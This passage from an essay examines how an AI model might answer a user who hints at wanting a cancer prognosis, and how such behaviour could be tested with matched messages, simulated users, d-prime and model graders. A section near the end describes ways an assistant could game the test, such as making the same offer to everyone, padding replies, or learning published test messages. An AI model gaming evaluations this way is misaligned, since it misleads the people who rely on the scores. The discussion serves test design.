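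Even the explanation of the drugs needs care. If the assistant calls FOLFOX "palliative chemotherapy", the user could learn from the term that their doctors don't expect a cure. The term could also be wrong for some people whose bowel cancer has spread only to the liver, because the drugs may make an operation possible. Saying that the drugs are used to "shrink the cancer or slow its growth" is true and leaves open whether a cure is possible. If the user then asks directly whether the drugs will get rid of the cancer, the assistant should answer directly.

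Suppose the user replies, "I want to know if I'll be there." This is now a request, and the assistant could write: "I can't tell you whether you will be, but I can tell you how people in a similar position tend to do. Some of it may be hard to read. Has anyone talked to you about an operation on your liver? It makes a big difference to the figures. Would you like a rough idea in words, or numbers?"

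A doctor can give a warning, then pause and watch the patient's face, but an assistant can pause only by ending its message. If it puts a warning and a figure in the same message, the user may see the figure before taking in the warning. The assistant asks about an operation because the answer would change the estimate, but a user who has heard nothing about an operation may guess why. If the user had written "Just give me the number", the assistant should have left out the choice between words and numbers.

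Say the user answers that nobody has mentioned an operation and that they want numbers. If the wedding is 18 months away, the assistant could write, using invented figures here: "Of 100 people in a similar position, about 55 are alive after 18 months and about 45 have died. Your oncologist knows things about you that could make your own chances better or worse. Would you like to stop there, or talk about what could change this?"

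The reply gives the chance of living to the date the user asked about, which a median would not give. It includes the people who died as well as those who lived, so it is harder to read as simple good news. It uses "alive" rather than "at the wedding" because some of the 55 may be too ill to go. It ends before offering comfort or advice because the user needs a chance to respond to the estimate first. The hospice clinicians mostly turned to comfort after the family had responded.

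### If the user declines

The user might instead answer the first reply with, "No, I just wondered about the drugs." The assistant should accept this, answer whatever comes next, and not bring up the wedding again. It should avoid saying "Whenever you're ready", which implies there is something to be ready for. If the user ignores the invitation and asks about nausea, the assistant should treat that as a refusal too.

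OpenAI gives similar advice for conversations that seem to be working against the user's long-term goals. The assistant should mention the concern briefly and, once the user understands it, respect their decision. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant states the scientific consensus but adds that it isn't there to persuade them. An assistant has even less reason to press a user who has declined to talk about the future, because that user hasn't claimed anything false.

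A refusal applies only to that invitation. If the user asks the next day how long people stay on FOLFOX, and adds that they are trying not to think about next summer, that new remark could justify another invitation.

If the user asks, "What do you mean?", the assistant has to be a little plainer. It could say, "I wasn't sure whether you were thinking about fitting treatment around the date, or about how things might be by then. You can ask me about either, or neither." This is more presumptuous than the first invitation because it suggests what the user might have been thinking, but repeating the same vague question would be annoying.

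### When the assistant should not wait to be asked

Some facts are so urgent that the assistant should state them immediately instead of offering to share them. For example, a user having FOLFOX chemotherapy might ask what to wear to a wedding in the cold and mention that they have a temperature of 39°C. Fever during chemotherapy can be a sign of a life-threatening infection, so the assistant should tell them to contact their hospital's emergency line at once, before it discusses clothes. The earlier calculation of harms was based on the assumption that ignorance harms only people who want to know. In this case ignorance would harm any user, so whether they want to know hardly matters.

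OpenAI's examples for video calls show how certain the assistant should be before it interrupts. It should warn a user who is working under scaffolding that looks about to fall. It should say nothing when a user steps away from a lit stove, but speak up if black smoke starts coming from the pan. Most prognoses are like the stove before the pan smokes, because waiting for the user's next message does no harm.

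A prognosis can be urgent when death is close. Suppose a woman asks whether to fly home this weekend or next, and mentions that her dying father has stopped drinking and that his breathing has changed. She hasn't asked how long he has, but these changes can mean he will die within days. If the assistant only compares fares, she may arrive too late. It should tell her that he may have very little time and that she should immediately ring the people caring for him.

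Her case also falls under another exception, which applies when someone is about to make a decision based on a false belief. If the user in the wedding example wrote, "I'm cancelling the liver surgeon, because FOLFOX will have cleared it by the wedding", the assistant should say that these drugs alone rarely clear cancer from the liver, and that it is worth hearing what the surgeon thinks before cancelling. It should correct the belief behind the decision and leave the rest, including survival figures, for the user to ask about.

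If the user expresses a hope rather than a decision, such as "I'm going to dance at that wedding", the assistant can let it stand, because nothing irreversible follows from it. But the assistant shouldn't confirm the hope. OpenAI rules out even white lies meant to make someone feel better. For example, when a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the assistant may not say it is sure she will.

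A stricter reading of OpenAI's honesty rule would leave no room for waiting. The October 2025 rule also forbids "lying by omission", which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A prognosis would do that for many patients, so an assistant would have to tell them. But OpenAI doesn't apply the idea that strictly everywhere. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI wants the assistant to hedge, in case a parent is reading with a child. Offering to explain a prognosis is better than hedging, since an assistant is hardly concealing something it has offered to explain.

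Asking also has a formal advantage, because the user may reply with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change the company's defaults on truthfulness only by explicit instruction, whereas they can change matters of style just by how they write. A user who answers an invitation with "No figures, please" has given such an instruction, but one who merely seems reluctant to hear a prognosis has not.

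### When the hint is a reason to withhold

The hint in the wedding message is a reason to offer more than the user literally asked for, but a hint of danger can be a reason to give less. In another example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a user says that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the assistant to express concern, tell the user that they are not alone and suggest a crisis line, without saying where to buy rope. In the reply that OpenAI marks as wrong, the assistant expresses sympathy and then recommends hardware stores and online shops.

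That wrong reply, like a decent reply to the wedding message, offers some sympathy and then answers the literal question. But the possible harm is different, since directions to a rope could help someone kill themselves.

The user may just be moving out and need to tie a mattress to a car. OpenAI asks for the safety-oriented reply when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", and people could reasonably disagree about whether unpaid rent and a rope meet that standard. But a false alarm does little harm, because a user with a mattress can explain or find a hardware store without help. Since the store is so easy to find, withholding its name also does little to protect a person in danger, and most of the benefit must come from responding to the person instead of the question.

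An assistant may also face both kinds of hint at once. For example, a user with advanced cancer might say that they don't want to be a burden and ask how many painkillers would be too many. They may be trying to avoid an accidental overdose, or they may be thinking about suicide. The assistant should ask plainly whether they are thinking of ending their life, because a general invitation to talk is too easy to avoid when failing to learn the answer could be fatal.

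OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. Articles about the new version in The Next Web and the German trade publication KIberblick don't mention the rope example, so it's unclear whether OpenAI kept it. The example is therefore good evidence only of what OpenAI wanted in October 2025.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec, and a critic

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A hint is such a situation, since the user has given no instruction about the thing they may want most.

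Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, which would rule out assuring the user that they will be at the wedding.

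A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context, such as earlier chats and stored memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should not use or mention context just because it is available. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and when a matter is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. In the wedding example, the user said that nobody had mentioned "that sort of time". The assistant can only infer that they are afraid of dying before the wedding, so under this guidance it should ask.

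*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant responding to a hint could break this rule by giving a figure because it predicts that the user would want one, or by staying silent because it predicts that the user couldn't bear to know.

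Mowshowitz considers the new version solid and broadly similar to the old one. His main new complaint is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a fair criticism for hints. In one example, described by KIberblick, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant. The model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues, and few people would disagree. In March, OpenAI had said that its examples usually involve hard prompts near an important decision boundary. The wedding message would be a better example by that standard, because thoughtful people would disagree about the reply. However, OpenAI deliberately keeps the number of examples small and relies on separate tests to cover more cases.

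The other complaint is that OpenAI removed sections such as "love humanity", along with the mention of kindness, when it retired its guidance on style. Mowshowitz argues that these were never merely matters of style. An assistant could fully respect the wedding user's agency and still send a reply nobody would want, such as "You have referred to a future event. Do you require prognostic information?" The value of care may be enough to prevent such replies, and experiments would be needed to show whether the deleted words made any difference. OpenAI says in any case that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

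### Is an offer paternalistic?

When a user hints that they want a prognosis, gently asking whether they would like to talk leaves the choice with them. One objection is that this treats adults as fragile, since they can ask for a prognosis if they want one. But paternalism usually means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and an offer doesn't do that. Saying nothing, though it goes unnoticed, is more paternalistic when the assistant does it because the user might be upset.

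The objection is much stronger once the user has asked. If someone types "Will I live to see it?" and the assistant first asks how they are feeling, what they already understand and whether someone is with them, it is holding back an answer from an adult who asked for it. After a direct question, the assistant should ask only about things that would change the content of the answer, or about how the user wants to receive it, and usually no more than once.

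Offers can also steer people. By asking about the wedding and not the side effects, the assistant suggests that the user ought to be thinking about the wedding. Repeating the user's own words reduces this effect but can't remove it.

### Would offers become tiresome?

An assistant that answered every mention of the future with a gentle question would soon become very irritating. The earlier invented example shows how quickly unneeded questions add up. Of 1,000 users who ask about a cancer drug and mention a future event, 50 are hinting for an estimate. The assistant correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 others.

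| What the assistant does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 300 |
| Makes an offer to everyone | 1,950 |
| Makes an offer to the 135 users it flags | 290 |
| Tells the 135 users it flags | 1,010 |

Making offers to the flagged users is barely better than ignoring hints. If the assistant halved its false alarms, the total would fall to about 195. If unwanted offers were weighted 6 instead of 2, the total would rise to 670, and the assistant would do better to make no offers. So the objection holds for an assistant that detects hints poorly or words its offers clumsily. A single sentence after a complete answer is about as unobtrusive as an offer can be, because the user can ignore it.

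### Is it a form of profiling?

To make an offer, the assistant has to guess at something private, and some users will dislike that even if the guess is right. Responding to a remark in the same message is hardly profiling, because the user has just written it and can expect the assistant to read it. Users have more reason to object if the assistant combines the remark with questions they asked at three in the morning last month, concludes that they are afraid of dying, and stores that conclusion.

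The guidance on context that KIberblick describes suggests that the assistant can respond to what the user wrote without saving its guess about why they wrote it, and that it should keep the subject out of other work. If the user later asks for help with an email to the florist, the draft should not hint that they may be too ill to attend, just as the pregnant woman's draft should not reveal her pregnancy.

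If the assistant forgot every refusal, a user who declined yesterday might face the same invitation today. But the guidance also warns against treating a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. If a user says "not tonight", the assistant shouldn't ask again that evening, but it can still respond if the user raises the subject months later.

Users may also ask why the assistant mentioned the wedding. Under the new guidance, it should answer fully and accurately. It could say: "You wrote that nobody had said anything about that sort of time, and I wasn't sure whether you wanted to talk about it." The user can still say they didn't want to.

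## How could this behaviour be tested?

A full test would need users whose wishes the testers know but the assistant doesn't, and conversations long enough for the assistant to discover them. Nobody appears to have published such a test for hints about hard information, but researchers have built many of its components.

### Writing matched conversations

Testers could start with the wedding message and write versions that each differ from it in one feature.

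| Change to the message | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Put the remarks about the wedding first | Whether the assistant replies differently to a foregrounded cue |
| Remove "Nobody has said anything about that sort of time" | Whether it reads a hint into a date alone |
| Remove both remarks | Whether it brings up survival with anyone who has cancer |
| Add "I'm not asking for a number" | Whether it respects an explicit limit |
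| Replace the last sentence with "Will I live to see it?" | Whether it gives an estimate to someone who asks |

The direct question is there because an assistant that never gave anybody a survival figure would otherwise look tactful.

A single edit can still change more than one thing. For example, moving the mention of the wedding to the front also changes how the question about FOLFOX sounds. Testers would therefore need many sets of messages on different subjects, such as a genetic test, a parent's dementia or a sick dog, so that the oddities of any one set don't determine the result.

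### Giving simulated users a hidden wish

For each opening message, testers could have a language model simulate a user who wants the fact, one who doesn't, and one who is undecided. Because all three would start with the same message, the assistant couldn't tell them apart in its first reply, so the test would measure how it finds out what the user wants. To test whether an assistant can notice clues in the wording, testers could ask people to imagine being one of these users and write their own opening messages.

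The simulated users also need instructions for later turns. A user who wants to know might hint again if the assistant ignores the mention of the wedding, and give up if it ignores the second hint too. A user who doesn't want to know might go back to asking about nausea. An undecided user might ask "Is it bad?" and then not want the details. A few users in every group should behave awkwardly, such as by accepting an offer out of politeness, because otherwise the test's design would guarantee that offers work perfectly.

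This sort of reticence is difficult for language models to simulate. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients. If a simulated user announces in the second message that they want a survival figure, the test no longer measures whether the assistant can recognise a hint. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, deals with oversharing by generating each of the patient's replies in two stages. If the interviewer's question doesn't match anything in the patient's hidden profile, the patient model is instructed to express uncertainty or report that the symptom is absent, and reveals nothing else. A test of hints could similarly keep the user's wish hidden until the assistant says something relevant to it.

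### Scoring what the assistant does

The conversations should run for several turns, since assistants in the sycophancy study often gave way only after their first reply. At each turn, the testers would record whether the assistant told the user the fact, offered to talk about it, or did not mention it. They would also record whether it answered the literal question, whether its figures were right, and whether it raised the subject again after the user had declined.

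Combining all this into one score would hide important differences. An assistant that doesn't respond to a hint and one that offers to talk both withhold the figure, but only the second gives the user an easy way to get it. For undecided users, telling isn't simply right or wrong, so the testers would check whether the assistant let these users hear part of the answer and stop.

### Two assistants that are right equally often

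Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 simulated users want a survival figure and 100 do not. Model A gives the figure to 80 of the users who want it and 40 of those who don't. Model B gives it to 45 who want it and 5 who don't. Model A makes the right choice for 80 users in the first group and 60 in the second, and Model B for 45 and 95, so each is right 70% of the time.

This percentage depends both on how well the assistant distinguishes users who want the fact from those who don't and on how much evidence it requires before telling them. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. In its model, each conversation gives the assistant some amount of evidence that the user wants the fact, and the assistant tells the user if that evidence passes a threshold. The amount varies within both groups but is higher on average for users who want the fact.

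The measure of separation is called d-prime (d′):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of users told the fact among those who want it, and F is the share told among those who don't. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Model A, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10. For Model B, it is −0.126 − (−1.645), or about 1.52. The threshold's position is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is zero if the assistant leans neither way, negative if it leans towards telling and positive if it leans towards silence.

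| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Told, of 100 who want the fact | 80 | 45 |
| Told, of 100 who do not | 40 | 5 |
| Right overall | 70% | 70% |
| Separation (d′) | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.29 | 0.89 |

Model B is better at distinguishing users who want the figure from those who don't, but it has a strong bias towards withholding it. If its developers lowered its threshold for giving the figure until it told 40 of the users who don't want it, as Model A does, it would tell about 90 of those who do. If Model A's developers made it as cautious as Model B, it would tell only about 29 of the users who want the figure. Changing the threshold would therefore fix most of Model B's problem, but Model A needs to get better at working out what users want.

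The percentage of right answers also depends on how many of the users in the test want the figure. If 90% of users wanted it, Model A would be right 78% of the time and Model B 50%. If 10% did, Model A would be right 62% of the time and Model B 90%. The values of d′ would stay the same, as long as the users in each group behaved as before.

These calculations assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, which may not be true. The sample is also too small to rule out chance. With 100 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. The testers would need roughly 420 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

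The example also doesn't account for offers to talk about the future. Model B didn't give the figure to 55 of the users who wanted it. If it offered most of them that conversation, its tendency to withhold the figure would do little harm. If it only explained the drugs, they would have had to ask outright or go without.

### Where do the correct labels come from?

In a simulation, the testers decide what each user wants, so their label for it is correct by definition. A test with real conversations needs another way to establish what each user wanted.

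Experts can judge the conversations. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, had two experts rate 12 conversations between people and older chatbots about medical scenarios, using a scheme from medical school admissions. The experts rated sensitivity and non-intrusiveness, which covers leaving people free to decide and involving them in the conversation. Their first ratings of non-intrusiveness agreed perfectly, and agreement was moderate to high overall. But they were rating the chatbots' behaviour, which is visible in the transcript, while what a user wants to know may not be. Doctors in the Dutch survey did little better than chance at guessing whether their own patients wanted to know their risk of dying within a year.

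The choice of experts matters too. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, relied on emergency physicians and notes in its limitations section that other specialists might judge urgency differently. Palliative care doctors might similarly hear more hints about dying than oncologists do.

The user's next message is better evidence of what the user wanted, because it comes from the user. It is also easy to collect, and conversation analysts use it to check their own interpretations. But it depends on what the assistant has just said. If an assistant ignored every hint and users only thanked it, their replies would look like evidence that it was right to ignore the hints. A user who wants the information can also decline an offer of it because the wording put them off.

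Researchers could also ask users afterwards what they had wanted. Users can report things that aren't in the transcript, but they may not remember accurately what they wanted before they heard the answer. Someone relieved by an estimate of how long they might live may say they had wanted it all along. Asking "Were you hoping to learn how long you might live?" also suggests bad news to a user who hadn't thought of it. The users who were most upset may not reply.

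All of these methods assume that the person already had a wish that could be identified. Somebody may mention the wedding before deciding whether they want to know, and the assistant's reply may then influence that decision. Asking more experts wouldn't produce a correct label in such a case, so annotators should be able to choose "unsettled". Humans may be better than models at using this label. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians who interviewed simulated patients marked 50% of the items on a form as unclear or not addressed, while a language model did so for only 22%. The clinicians may have covered fewer topics in their interviews, but the model was apparently also more likely to give definite answers based on little evidence.

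### What existing tests offer

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the test closest in structure to this design. It tested ten models as primary care assistants in 1,200 invented cases. A language model plays the patient, working from a story, a task and a personality that the assistant can't see. The assistant has a medical record and 15 tools for jobs like booking appointments, and the conversation lasts up to 15 turns. Two models then apply 102 criteria and give scores from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clinical safety and conversational quality.

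All ten models had pass rates of 93% or more for completing the patient's task, but their pass rates for triage, which means working out how urgent a problem is, ranged from 32% to 88%. The assistants often processed a routine request, such as a refill, without asking any clinical questions, even when the patient took a complicated mix of drugs. An assistant that explains FOLFOX and says nothing more does much the same thing. The strongest models gave out crisis numbers when a patient explicitly mentioned suicidal thoughts, but missed signs that were only in the context.

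Triage scores were also lower with patients who disclosed little, such as those who were terse, stoic or sceptical. GPT-5.5's average score differed by 0.79 points between the patient personality types it handled best and worst. Testers would miss this effect if they included only chatty, cooperative users.

PatientAgentBench doesn't test hints, because its simulated patients have instructions to lead with their most pressing concern. Their profiles say whether they would prefer a phone call or a visit, but not how much bad news they want to hear. Testers could add this preference without rebuilding the rest, because the software generates cases from a list of attributes they can change.

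*When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to modelling the wish for information. It describes simulated patients built for nursing students to practise on. Eight components, each using a language model, track things such as how threatened the patient feels, how much they trust the nurse, and whether they understand as much as they feel they need to. One component then determines whether the patient asks now or waits. The patient waits if the nurse is busy with something urgent or has promised to explain. If the nurse's answer is inadequate, the patient asks one follow-up question and then drops the subject.

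Forty nursing students each had one conversation with a simulated patient, and three nursing experts rated every conversation. The average ratings on a five-point scale were 4.57 for whether the questions reflected plausible needs, 4.07 for their timing and 4.04 overall. The study didn't include a simpler simulated patient for comparison, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the eight components were necessary.

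These patients ask their questions openly, so testing hints would require another decision about how to ask. But the central idea transfers well. A user who doesn't want a prognosis may feel that they already know enough, however little they know.

OpenAI's HealthBench is much larger but less suitable. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria for judging replies, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), and a bad reply can lose points. But the tested model only writes the next reply to a fixed conversation, so HealthBench can show whether a model makes an offer, but not what the model does when the user declines.

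HealthBench is also becoming less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026) reviewed 388 medical benchmarks to build an index, ran HealthBench on eight models, and left it out because the scores didn't distinguish the models well enough. The index instead includes HealthBench Professional, a harder successor in which a model replies to 525 queries from clinicians. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, gives a score of 63.4% on it, which leaves room for improvement.

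The ten highest-ranked models in the index all did best on the part of HealthBench Professional that concerns communication with patients, with a median of 69.1 out of 100. These scores have limited relevance here because the person asking is a clinician, and a model that helps a doctor phrase a letter may still handle a frightened patient badly. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, classed only 150 of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria as non-clinical, a group that includes seeking context as well as formatting. The index has no benchmark meant mainly for patients and the public, and only 79 of the 388 candidates involved several rounds of interaction.

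### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The people sent short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The simulators also gave more specific information and complained less when something went wrong. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulators.

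In a test of hints, this bias would favour offering to share the information, because a cooperative simulated user answers an offer clearly and accurately, whereas a real user might ignore it, misread it or say "maybe". Offering could therefore appear to work best only because the simulated users were so cooperative.

Telling the simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

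*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real chatbot users who wanted help with coding or writing. Its measure of difference is zero when two groups behave identically. Two groups of real users differed by about 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, differed from real users by 0.25 and 0.47. A conversation about dying is presumably more like a writing request than a coding request, so the larger gap for writing is discouraging. A mixture of simulators with different habits behaved more like real users, which is a good reason for testers to use more than one.

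Simulated patients are also too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared how 17 models and real people filled in psychiatric questionnaires. Among respondents with the same total score, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real ones. They tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people have some symptoms severely and others not at all. By analogy, 420 simulated users who don't want a prognosis might behave like a few people repeated many times, and the sample size calculated above would then be far too small.

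In the same study, giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms and asking it only to put them into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Testers could likewise base each simulated user on one patient's survey answers about what they want to know and why, rather than only on the label "does not want to know".

None of these comparisons involved people hinting at a painful question. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the simulated conversations, including easy and hard ones, to see whether the ranking of assistants stays the same. In a test of how assistants respond to hints, some of those people would need to have been seriously ill.

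### Can a model grade the replies?

Thousands of conversations are too many for experts to read, so testers usually have a language model apply the criteria. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians on a measure that averages performance on "met" and "not met" judgements, where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of the same data and got 0.707. Both scores are close to how well physicians agree with one another. That is reassuring about the grader but less so about the criteria, because physicians evidently disagree fairly often about whether they are met.

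In PatientAgentBench, the jury's scores were within one point of the clinicians' in 79–93% of cases, depending on the dimension, while pairs of clinicians were that close in 63–93%. But one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, because a jury that gave every conversation a 3 would be within one point of any score from 2 to 4. The jury was also stricter than the clinicians on clinical safety, by nearly a point on average. Its two members, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, finished first and second among the tested models. They may have ranked highest because they are the best, but graders can also favour their own work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review, describes evidence that scores are too high when the grading model also wrote the criteria.

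A grader can rank conversations well but score them poorly. Cai and colleagues had four models rate the same 40 conversations that the nursing experts rated. For how readily the patient took the initiative, the experts' average score was 4.28 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 2.90. Its average was the furthest of the four from the experts', but its ranking of the conversations was the closest to theirs. Testers could use such a grader to compare two assistants, but not to decide whether either was good enough.

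High agreement can also be nearly meaningless. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two reviewers gave the same verdict on 93.7% of criteria, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was close to zero because they approved almost everything. Over-disclosure may be rare enough to cause the same problem. If it happens in 5% of conversations, a grader that never reports it will be right 95% of the time. Testers should therefore measure separately how many real cases the grader catches and how many it reports by mistake.

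Clarifying the criteria may not solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that a method for clarifying criteria without human labels made model graders agree more with each other but not with people.

A model can reliably detect whether a reply contains a survival figure. Judging whether "I'm here if anything else is on your mind" counts as an offer is harder, and judging whether an offer gave away bad news is hardest. People who have been patients should make that last judgement, at least for a sample large enough to check the model's grades.

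### How an assistant could game the test

An assistant could do well by making the same offer to everybody, without distinguishing hints from ordinary remarks. If the simulated users answer truthfully, those who want the figure get it and the others don't, so the final outcomes look perfect. Using the invented values from the earlier cost model, where lower scores are better, this assistant would score 300 on the 200 users in the example, compared with 380 for Model B and 520 for Model A.

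If every user in the test gave a possible hint, the test would reward an assistant that offers hard information every time. To prevent this, the test should include versions of the message without any remark about the future, and these should far outnumber the versions with hints, as they presumably do in real use. An assistant that always offers would then lose points for each needless question. The testers should also report how often the assistant makes an offer in each version, since a habitual offer would appear about equally often in all of them.

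A reply can also score well by being long, because one that explains the drugs, gives a figure, offers sympathy and suggests a counsellor meets most criteria. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. A test of hints should also deduct points for an unwanted figure, wherever it appears and however kind the rest of the reply is.

Developers may also train on published test messages, and a model could then learn to ask a gentle question whenever a message mentions a wedding and a cancer drug. New subjects and private test sets help, as do decoy messages that resemble hints, such as one from a user who mentions the wedding because they need to know whether oxaliplatin will make it painful to hold a cold glass of champagne.

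### Testing with people who are ill

Simulations can't show whether a reply comforts or hurts a real person, but the people whose reactions matter most are also the easiest to harm. It would be indefensible to randomly choose which people with cancer hear a survival figure when they have only hinted at wanting one, because some of them would learn something they didn't want to know.

Healthy volunteers can act out the wedding message, as participants acted out symptoms in the conversations that Amelung and colleagues analysed. This is safe, but a volunteer who reads that 45 in 100 people die within 18 months is not reading about their own prognosis. Their answers are useful for finding clumsy wording but much less useful for measuring distress.

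Consent is also awkward, because participants who know that the researchers are studying hints about prognosis will hint differently or just ask. But hiding this from them would mean deceiving people who are seriously ill. The researchers could reasonably tell participants that the study concerns conversations about illness, that some replies may be upsetting, and that they can rule out any subject beforehand. This would make the conversations somewhat less natural.

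A cautious programme would start with simulated users, then ask bereaved relatives and people who have finished treatment to read the transcripts and mark where they would have wanted the assistant to stop. Only assistants that did well would be tested with consenting patients, with a clinician available during the conversation. The researchers could compare two wordings of an offer to give a figure, instead of comparing giving it with withholding it, so that nobody would receive a figure without accepting the offer.
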